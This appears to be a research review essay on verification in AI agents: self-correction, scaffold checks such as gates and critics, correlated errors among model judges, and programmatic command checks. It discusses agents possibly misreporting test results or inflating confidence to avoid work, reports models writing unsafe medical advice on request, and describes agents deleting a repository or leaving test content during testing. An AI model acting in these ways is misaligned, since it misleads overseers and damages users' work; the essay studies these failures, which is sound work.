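The instructions did most to reduce the models' tendency to pick the first option. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. A measure of how little position affected the choice improved by 40.5% with the instructions. That figure is hard to interpret because a model gets the best score by picking the first option half the time, which is still more often than chance. The instructions made almost no difference to the models' tendency to change their preference between two items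 when the items swapped places. They raised accuracy by 5.9% on questions that can lead a model to rely on a social stereotype.

On judgement tasks, which included anchoring and sunk costs, the instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4%. A model can ignore an option's position when told to, but to correct for an anchor it also has to work out how far the anchor has moved its estimate, and it may overcorrect. The way accuracy was measured may also explain part of the drop. An answer counted as right if it matched the model's own answer to the same question without the misleading element. An instruction that changed the model's answers for any other reason would therefore lower measured accuracy, even if the new answers were better.

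A warning about irrelevant details did not help small models answer medical questions. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, presented 300 cases in three patient voices and told three versions of Qwen2.5 to ignore writing style and background unless clinically relevant. The largest version got 56.2% right with the warning and 56.3% without it. Either way, it answered about a third of the cases correctly when they were presented in one voice and wrongly when they were presented in another.

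Structured reflection involves more than a warning, and it had some of the better results with doctors. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) gave five models 50 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with three prompts. The first only asked for possible diagnoses and their probabilities. The second told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis before giving a revised answer. The third asked it to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis against the evidence and then defend or change it.

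Patel converted each of the 750 written answers into a diagram linking findings to diagnoses. The reflection prompt led models to give 33% more reasoning that separates one diagnosis from another, such as noting a finding that fits one disease but not the other. The prompt did not make a model's reasoning more consistent across similar cases. Diagrams for two related illnesses were no more alike than diagrams for two unrelated ones.

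This is weak evidence against reflection. Similar cases may call for different reasoning, and Patel had no diagrams from doctors for comparison. The method also detected shared medical content poorly. Even when the software analysed the same answer twice, the content of the two diagrams matched at only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also reflected within a single response, so it never returned to a finished answer as a doctor does in a time-out. The experiment does show that a model can follow all the steps of reflection, and write more analysis as a result, without reasoning more uniformly.

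### Newer models

The coding study used models that are now several generations old. As agents solve more tasks of that kind, some of their overconfidence will disappear without any improvement in how well they judge their own work. For example, a reviewer that always predicts about a 75% chance of success becomes well calibrated once the agent succeeds 75% of the time, even if the reviewer still cannot tell which patches will fail.

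More recent models still tend to settle on an answer too early. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has been testing them on its own work and judging them by the standards it applies to employees. In its October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

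*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but that no model met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference may keep its draft after reconsidering it, even when shown a better version.

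*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, grouped them into 136 sets of four close variants, and gave each model six tries at every question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% correctly. At that accuracy, a reminder to reconsider every answer would lower the score unless it were at least about 44 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

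Models can also reason for longer before answering, which is the nearest equivalent to a doctor slowing down. Kelly and colleagues measured the effect strictly, by how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each. With more reasoning, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images.

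That difference matters because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If a model miscounts the mugs, further reasoning starts from the wrong count. Similarly, the residents who used a checklist on a heart simulator improved only when they could examine the simulator again. A model might do better if it could enlarge part of the picture, but Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools.

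Simply trying again might fix some errors. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, so a second attempt could produce the right answer. The model would still have to select the correct answer from the two.

The models gave most of their wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a hedge is a useful warning.

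### Honest error or cheating?

An agent that gives failed work a high chance of success may be making an honest error, or it may be knowingly making a false report. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration from alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as people want. A model can do exactly what its developers intended and still be overconfident in wrong answers, so better alignment would not necessarily correct the overconfidence.

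The design of the coding study makes cheating an unlikely explanation. The reviewers were fresh instances that had not written the patches, and they gained nothing obvious by approving them. They could not run the tests, so they were not hiding a failure they had seen. Gemini also gave GPT's patches an average of 91%, which fits poorly with the idea that reviewers were protecting their own work.

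An agent's own record can provide stronger evidence of whether an error is honest. If an agent sees a test fail and then reports that all tests passed, it had the information to tell the truth. If it never ran the test and believed the code was right, the report is an honest error. Researchers could also tell some agents that a low estimate will lead to more work, and others that it will have no consequences. An honest but overconfident agent should give about the same estimate in both conditions, while one that misstates its confidence to avoid work should give higher estimates in the first. None of these studies included that comparison.

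The models' stated confidence would help to interpret the medical results. Hu and colleagues point out that tests which score answers only as right or wrong reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model trained that way may pick an option in which it has little confidence. Handler and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with each multiple-choice answer but did not report the ratings. High ratings on the questions with no right option would indicate confident errors, and low ones would indicate guesses made despite permission to abstain. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, because a model that fails to abstain may not have detected its uncertainty or may not have followed the instruction. A gate enforced by software can address the second failure by making an agent stop, but it does not help the agent detect what it is missing.

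Evidence from a model's internal activity is easy to misread. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect bias from this activity, and it was right more than 99% of the time, but it was actually detecting whether the prompt contained a debiasing instruction. They had to redesign the experiment so that both sets of prompts contained instructions of the same form.

Models sometimes give unsafe advice even when they have reached the right diagnosis, a failure that is neither cheating nor confident error. Handler and colleagues also used 191 messages that physicians had written to push a model into unsafe advice. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for a note sending the child home with antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis and wrote the note anyway. Reconsidering the diagnosis would not have protected the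 child, because it was already correct.

Kelly and colleagues found a different kind of failure in simple text tasks, mostly in the smallest models. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one. In Reason's terms this is a slip, and comparing the final answer with the working would catch it.

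## Which checks built into an agent's scaffold improve its work?

An agent's scaffold can impose many checks, such as making the agent compare its final answer with its working. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such checks into four layers by when they happen and who carries them out.

Standing instructions are text that the scaffold gives the agent before it starts. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) recorded sessions in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was instructed to "proactively run tests, lint and do whatever you need" to make sure the task was complete. (To lint code is to scan it for common mistakes.) The paper also captured instructions from Anthropic's Claude Code, which put more emphasis on faithfully reporting failed tests and skipped steps.

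Reminders reach the agent while it works, for example just after it edits a file. A completion gate acts when the agent tries to finish, which the scaffold detects when the agent replies without using a tool. Instead of accepting the work, the scaffold sends a message that makes the agent resume it. In the fourth layer, a critic tests the work before the scaffold accepts it and reports any problems to the agent to fix.

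Some scaffolds check smaller units of work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a model is prompted to write a checklist for judging the agent's next action before the action runs. Each item must be observable, such as whether a prerequisite is in place. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, divided tasks into steps and let the agent move on only when a verifying model accepted the current one. An agent booking a trip, for instance, had to record a suitable outbound flight before choosing the return. Across four kinds of problem, steps written by people generally helped more than steps written by a model. With the right steps, a small model could outperform a much larger one without any.

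### Why rereading is a weak check

Prompts for these checks often tell the agent to run its work instead of rereading it. This advice stems from early research on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this usually made answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, because the wrong options often looked plausible enough for it to switch to them.

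Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right, so the spoil rate was zero by design. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key the same way, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions.

Newer models gain more from reviewing their own answers, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models changed right answers to wrong ones and the reverse, so readers can calculate both rates.

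| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Catch rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Expert-level exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

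In the logic puzzles, the model had to find true and false values that satisfy a formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by putting the values into the formula. On the other tasks, the model mostly had to rely on its own judgment, and it changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

More accurate models are not always better at correcting their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models got 94% of answers right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The few errors that a strong model makes may be the hardest to correct. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when models reason at length before they answer, in most cases fewer than 2% of their reconsiderations turn a wrong answer into a right one.

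A coding agent can get outside feedback by running its program and reading the result, but often it doesn't. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, LangChain, a company that makes agent software, reports that the most common failure of its coding agent was to write a solution, reread its own code, decide that it looked fine and stop. When Zhang and colleagues ran agents without added checks, the agents ran a recognisable test after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files, before the next edit or the end of the run.

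### A checklist for finishing

*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) contains the full instructions for a general-purpose agent, including six things to do before it declares success.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Reread every changed file | Catches typing errors, and edits that look right alone but are wrong in the whole file |
| After changing any code, run a named command that checks it for errors, and fix them all | Catches mechanical mistakes |
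| Compare each of the user's requirements with the result | Catches requirements that the agent missed or misread |
| Delete the temporary files created during the task, and no others, then list the folder to confirm | Keeps the project tidy without destroying anyone else's files |
| If any check fails, keep working | Stops the agent from dismissing a failure as minor |
| After three failed attempts at the same fix, rethink from scratch | Breaks a loop of repeated wrong fixes |

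Most items on the list concern steps an agent might skip. Only the comparison with the user's requirements directly addresses a misunderstanding of the task, and that comparison relies on the agent's own judgment.

The second item used to read "Run required checks; fix failures". An analysis of real tasks found that the agent skipped those checks in 7 of the 10 that involved changing code. Sen then rewrote the item to name the command and the file types that require it, but does not report how often the agent now complies. Results for another rule, which requires the agent to start by reading a file of project instructions, are a reason for caution. One rewording improved compliance in tests, yet the agent never read the file in 92% of 91 real tasks. Stronger wording later raised compliance in tests to 100%.

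Sen's checklist is a standing instruction, so the agent can ignore it. LangChain instead used software that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and prompts it to check its work against the task. Its agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model. But the company had also rewritten the agent's instructions, told it more about its working folders, added warnings about time and adjusted how long it reasoned, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the check contributed. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman say that developers often see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. They recommend also testing directly whether the agent does what the developer wants.

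### Seventeen designs compared

Zhang and colleagues tested checks one at a time, comparing 17 designs with a baseline that had none of them. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Seven coding models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times under each design. Without the checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench ones.

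The table gives the range of average gains, in percentage points, for the designs in each layer. Costs are multiples of the baseline and include the critic's work and any repairs.

| Layer | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
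| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 (rejection gates) | 1.48 to 1.56 (rejection gates) |
| Separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Instructions and reminders cost little, and some designs saved money because the agents wrote less. Their benefit depended on small details of how they were presented. Standing instructions worked better when they were placed among the developer's instructions than when the scaffold attached them to the user's request. Presenting a reminder after edits as a message from the user raised the average gain on Terminal-Bench but eliminated it on SWE-bench.

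The mildest gate was an instruction to the agent to reread its changes, which brought almost no benefit on average. Other gates were instructions to run its work. With a rejection gate, the agent received a fixed message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, whether or not its work was right. This gate's cost was high because agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps after the message, compared with 4 to 6 after the request to reread.

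A gate that runs only when an agent finishes also misses agents that never finish. Kimi-K2.7-Code reached the gate in only 50% to 65% of its Terminal-Bench runs under the three gates for which the paper gives figures. Some designs therefore also triggered the gate once 80% of the allotted time had passed. This raised the average gain from a rejection gate from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 points on SWE-bench.

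Critics did best overall. A critic started with no memory of the work, could run the agent's program but not change it, and had to support its verdict with tests it had run. All the critics used Qwen3.7-Plus, which was cheaper than every coding model except DeepSeek V4-Flash. Even at the top of the cost range, the best critic design would raise the cost per solved Terminal-Bench task by about 7%, while the best gate would raise it by at least 44%.

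Some of the critics' advantage may come from better instructions rather than from being separate from the agent. Their instructions were far more thorough than any gate's message. The critic had to list and weight every requirement, and ask where a solution that looked right could still be wrong. No design gave those instructions to the agent itself, so the comparison does not show that separation alone makes a checker better.

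More reviewing raised accuracy slightly more. On Terminal-Bench, one round with one critic gave an average accuracy of 62.7% at $0.47 per run. A second round raised this to 65.6% at $0.61, and four critics reviewing the same version gave 65.8% at $0.62. The effect again differed between models, with the second round raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### Differences between models, and chance

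Every layer made some models worse on some tasks. Accuracy fell below the model's baseline in 9 of 28 comparisons with standing instructions, 11 of 42 with reminders, 27 of 112 with gates and 5 of 56 with critics. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench when a gate prompted it to run and check its work, although Qwen3.8-Max gained 12 points with the same gate.

One model can also dominate an average. Critics raised Kimi's SWE-bench score by 14 to 21 points. Without Kimi, the critics' average gain on SWE-bench would be only 1.9 to 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the early rejection gate, though the critics would still be much cheaper.

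Zhang and colleagues also had people compare results from 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, without telling them which version had been made with a check. They scored each check by subtracting the percentage of comparisons that favoured the baseline from the percentage that favoured the checked version. Critics averaged between +13 and +24 points across seven models, while the instructions, reminder and gate scored between −3 and +3. One model, Qwen3.8-Max, raised the critics' averages considerably. It scored between +71 and +92 with critics, while the other six models averaged only about +4 to +13.

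The task sets are small. The researchers describe a set of 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, but most models' results change in steps of 1.2 points, or one run in 84, which suggests that the comparisons used 28. The steps on SWE-bench, by the same reasoning, suggest 29. If all runs were independent, chance could move one model's Terminal-Bench result by about 15 points in either direction, and the average of seven models by about 6. The true margins are probably narrower, because the baseline and the checked runs used the same tasks. The best critic result is much larger than chance could plausibly explain, but most of the gains from instructions, reminders and gates are not.

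Differences of a point or two between designs mean very little. One critic design reached 62.7% on Terminal-Bench and another reached 62.0%, but the first has the smaller reported gain because its baseline was 56.8%, while the other's was 55.1%.

The choice of tasks may have made all the designs look better than they were. For SWE-bench, the researchers used the baseline results to adjust the set to include tasks with room for improvement. If they reused those baseline runs in the final comparison, some tasks would be included only because the models had been unlucky with them. Any design would then seem to help, just as a checklist can seem to help when a hospital adopts it after an unusually bad quarter.

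### What the checks found and broke

Zhang and colleagues publish ten pairs of runs, one run in each pair with a check and one without. They chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each outcome is.

In one task, Kimi had to fix lines that ran into the margin of a document by replacing words with synonyms from an approved list. After a reminder to run what it had changed, it confirmed that the document compiled and that no line was too long, then finished, but some of its replacements broke the rules. In the run without reminders, Kimi compared its replacements with the list and passed.

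DeepSeek V4-Flash made a similar error when it had to speed up a database query. It checked that the new query gave identical results and found that it cut the time from four minutes to 0.76 seconds. To pass, the query could be at most 5% slower than a reference solution, but in the grader's test it took 0.82 seconds, against 0.61 for the reference. Without reminders, the same model had tried several faster versions and kept the best.

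Testing can also damage finished work. Kimi had set up a server that published the contents of two branches of a project, and a gate required it to run the system as a real user would. It pushed test content to both branches and left it there, and the work failed. Qwen3.7-Max, which had a standing instruction to test, failed the same task after deleting the project's repository to prepare for another test. The deletion also removed the part that published updates. Instructions to test on a copy might have prevented both failures. The critics had a similar rule, which confined their experiments to a temporary folder.

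The critics succeeded by trying inputs that the agent had not tried. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines that contain an internet address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but it missed the date when the critic tried a line with the date before the address. The agent repaired the pattern and passed. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max translated an old accounting program into Python. A critic tested a payment larger than the payer's balance and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the original had none, which broke the format of the record.

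MiniMax also found the problem with the dates without a critic. After a rejection gate returned the task as incomplete, it ran more tests, eventually including one with a date before an address, and corrected the pattern. So the model could find this error by itself but had stopped too early. The critic's advantage was that it reported exactly what was wrong.

A check can find a real error too late for the agent to fix it. In one run, a critic found that GLM-5.2's program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled its tasks, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent completed a repair.

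### How many errors did the critics catch?

Zhang and colleagues report only final accuracy. To measure catch and spoil rates, they would have had to grade each piece of work twice, just before the check and again after the agent responded to it. This would be impossible for instructions and reminders, because they shape the work from the start and there is no earlier version to grade.

The formula for accuracy after a check does give the combinations that fit a result. If *g* is the gain in accuracy, then:

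c = (g + a·s) / (1 − a)

The best critic design raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 55.1% to 64.6%. To produce that gain, it could have corrected about 21% of the wrong answers without making any right ones wrong, or corrected about 27% while making 5% of the right ones wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time would gain 2.1 points at the first pair of rates and lose 1.8 at the second. None of the seven models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models would probably have made fewer errors for the critic to correct.

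Critics may spoil less correct work than gates do. The scaffold accepts work unchanged if a critic approves it, so the agent can be led to alter correct work only when the critic objects. A gate, by contrast, sends all work back to the agent for another look. After a rejection message presented as the user's, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of the Terminal-Bench runs that reached the gate. More than half of the baseline runs on Terminal-Bench succeeded, so many of those changes must have been to work that was already correct.

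The critics provide incomplete protection. They were instructed to withhold approval whenever a test was inconclusive, which could lead them to object to sound work, and the paper does not report how often that happened. In the standard design, the scaffold also accepted the agent's revised version without a second review.

### A step that runs and a test that matters

Lucian Leape thought Ontario's surgical checklist failed because teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Researchers can largely rule out that explanation for an agent, because its scaffold records every command. When reminders were presented as coming from the user, the agent ran something within two turns after 90% to 97% of them, and ran a recognisable test after 58% to 72%. The average gain on Terminal-Bench was still only 5.4 points.

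Software can make an agent run a test but can't by itself ensure that the agent chooses a relevant one. An agent that has misunderstood the task will tend to test its work against that misunderstanding, and a critic may share it. Similarly, a surgical team can complete every item on its checklist when the decision to operate was wrong.

A mathematical proof can succeed on the wrong claim. Zhai and colleagues asked agents to write precise claims about what a program does, which software then tried to prove. For a program that adds numbers in a loop, two agents wrote claims that covered only inputs of zero or less, and the proofs succeeded. The researchers caught the omission only because they had separately listed inputs that any acceptable claim had to cover.

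## When does a second checker see what the first one missed?

A second checker can find errors that the first one missed only if it brings something the first one lacked. That may be knowledge, as when a list names a disease the doctor had not thought of. It may be a fresh view, because the second checker has not already settled on an answer. Or it may be new evidence, such as the result of a test that nobody had run.

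Suppose a worker gets 20% of tasks wrong and a checker misses 30% of errors, whatever their cause. Then 6% of tasks end in an error that nobody notices (0.20 × 0.30). Now suppose that half of the worker's errors come from beliefs the checker shares. The checker always misses those and misses 30% of the rest, so the figure rises to 13%. If the worker's error rate is *e*, the shared fraction of errors is *b*, and the checker misses a fraction *m* of the others:

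undetected errors = e × [b + (1 − b) × m]

A second independent checker would reduce the 6% to 1.8%. If the second checker had the same blind spot as the first, the 13% would fall only to 10.9%, and adding more such checkers could not bring it below 10%.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

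false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, 9.8% of false claims get past both at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% do at a correlation of 0.26. If each model accepts only 15% and the correlation stays at 0.36, the figure falls to 6.8%. Improving the models' accuracy can therefore reduce shared misses more than lowering the correlation between their errors.

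Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, the first for models of the same family and the second for models of different families, using a simple classifier that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Changing families therefore had no reliable benefit. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

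Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models that both label "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true must share an error. But if both label only the false claim as true, this check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false, and contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%.

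Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

By this measure, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and at the same correlation even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. On two further datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than its best member.

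Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. People's errors overlap too, but apparently less, since the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes by the same measure.

Legal questions have clearer answers, and models often made the same mistakes on those too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others can outvote a model that is right. Sending every disagreement to a person would recover more of those right answers, though that person would also have to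 review many questions the majority had got right.

Better models may share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of accurate models agreed more often than less accurate pairs when both models were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed. All these measurements come from models older than today's best, so the exact figures are out of date. If the pattern has continued, newer models make fewer errors, but a second model misses a larger share of those that remain.

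Developers often stop a model from judging its own answers, but similarity also affects the scores it gives other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that every judge model it tested gave higher scores to models that were more similar to itself.

### A different model or a fresh start?

Finding errors in a long piece of work is a different task from answering a yes-or-no question. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including program code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Some reviewers were new sessions of the same model that saw the work but not the conversation that produced it. Others were models from OpenAI and Google.

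One fresh review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus. GPT-5.4 was the strongest reviewer, so the gain may not come from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the difference. A review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than one by Opus itself.

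The comparison may also be unfair to Opus, because Song matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and in one run Opus wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English. The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

Starting a fresh session made little difference by itself. Opus found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the original conversation, though a slightly larger share of its findings were correct in the fresh session. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported that fresh sessions did better than a single review in the same conversation, based on one of three runs. When Song used all the runs except one with unreliable records, chance could explain the difference. The only clear advantage of a fresh session was over a second review in the same conversation.

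A reviewer who starts afresh can even miss errors because the evidence needed to spot them may be in the conversation. Suppose a developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the agent's design says five minutes. A reviewer who sees only the design can understand it perfectly and still approve it. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted errors of this and other kinds in 47 software designs. The table shows the share of errors each type of review found.

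| Planted error | Fresh reviewer with the conversation | Fresh reviewer with the design only | Five-stage review of the design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| The design contradicts an agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| The error is visible in the design itself | 87.5% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The 0.2% is low because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reader could detect from the design alone, so the other rows are more informative. Reading the conversation helped the reviewer find many more omissions but made almost no difference to the errors that anyone could see. The conversations were short scripts in which each decision appeared once, so a reviewer might gain less from a long, muddled one.

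In Google's five-stage review, several fresh agents read the same design for different purposes. It took five times as long as a single review and found fewer of the planted errors. Pooling three separate single reviews took less time and found more, 54.4% of all planted errors compared with 44.9%. But someone had to read about 69 findings instead of 21, and most matched no planted error.

Human inspectors face the same trade-off between finding more errors and raising fewer false alarms. Farrag summarises experiments from the 1990s on inspecting software requirements. Inspectors who each worked through a specific scenario found more faults than those who used a checklist or no set method, and teams covered more when their members read from different perspectives. When inspectors met to combine their results, they could lose findings that individuals had made, but pooling their lists without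 a meeting could raise more false alarms.

A reviewer who sees an earlier reviewer's conclusion can also lose a fresh view. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to give each of 20 texts a score out of 5. In one condition, the prompt included a low score that an earlier version had supposedly received, but which the researchers had chosen at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

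The same anchoring appeared in a classification task from industry. Showing judges a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the scoring test that included one. A scaffold can avoid the problem by giving the reviewer the user's requirements and withholding earlier verdicts.

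### Checks by ordinary programs

An ordinary program, such as a compiler, does not share a language model's beliefs. It applies a fixed rule and gives the same result each time. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects an agent's shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, before they run. It makes three checks:

- It uses the shell's own parser to confirm that the command is correctly formed.
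- It confirms that the program named in the command exists on the computer.
- It compares the command's options with those in the program's help text.

The test used 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them invalid. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands. Every false alarm came from the third check, when the checker failed to find a real option in the help text.

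Those false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, because agents seldom write invalid commands. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, the checker would catch about 19 of the 20 invalid commands in every 1,000 and raise 98 false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact checks, and warning the agent when an option looks unfamiliar. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% and missed no more errors. However, none of the invented errors was of that kind, so the test could not have shown whether ignoring such options lets errors through.

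A program can also catch errors that produce no error message. An agent may try to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since gained a line near the top. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and appears to succeed. In Althoubi's tests, when the text had moved by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. If the agent instead has to quote the text it wants to replace, the editing program can reject the edit when it finds no exact match, and the agent can try again. Exact matching never changed the wrong text in these tests, but it rejected more than four-fifths of the edits after the file had changed.

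None of this shows whether an action is a good idea. When Qwen3.7-Max deleted its own project's repository to prepare for a test, it presumably used a valid command. An edit can be made in the right place and still contain a logical error. A test that an agent writes for its own work is an ordinary program too, but it can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, as the proofs about inputs of zero or less did.

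### Who can stop the work?

A correct warning achieves nothing if the agent ignores it. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) argues that a verdict on the work must come from outside the component that did it, and that the scaffold must enforce that verdict. The design also limits retries. If the work still fails, the system declines to answer and reports which check stopped it, so the recipient can tell a checked answer from a refusal.

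A test of part of the design used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on five questions that each required four linked facts. Without checks, the agent answered none of the questions in two passes, because it kept searching until it ran out of steps or reached the provider's limit. With checks by ordinary programs, it answered four of the five and declined the other, and a second pass exactly repeated these results. The checked version also had a rule against repeating the same action, which may explain much of the improvement.

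Ordinary programs made eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. The other came from a judge, which was the same model as the agent and so added no extra knowledge. The judge detected that the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line program to catch the same error in future. The judge also rejected all five plans it reviewed because they could not guarantee what a search would find, but no plan can guarantee that.

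Programmed checks on individual steps missed an error in how the steps fitted together. An agent had to name the son of an Italian explorer of North America's east coast. It found the right region in the first step, then the wrong navigator, and then James Cook. Every check passed because each result was the right type of answer and appeared in the source text.

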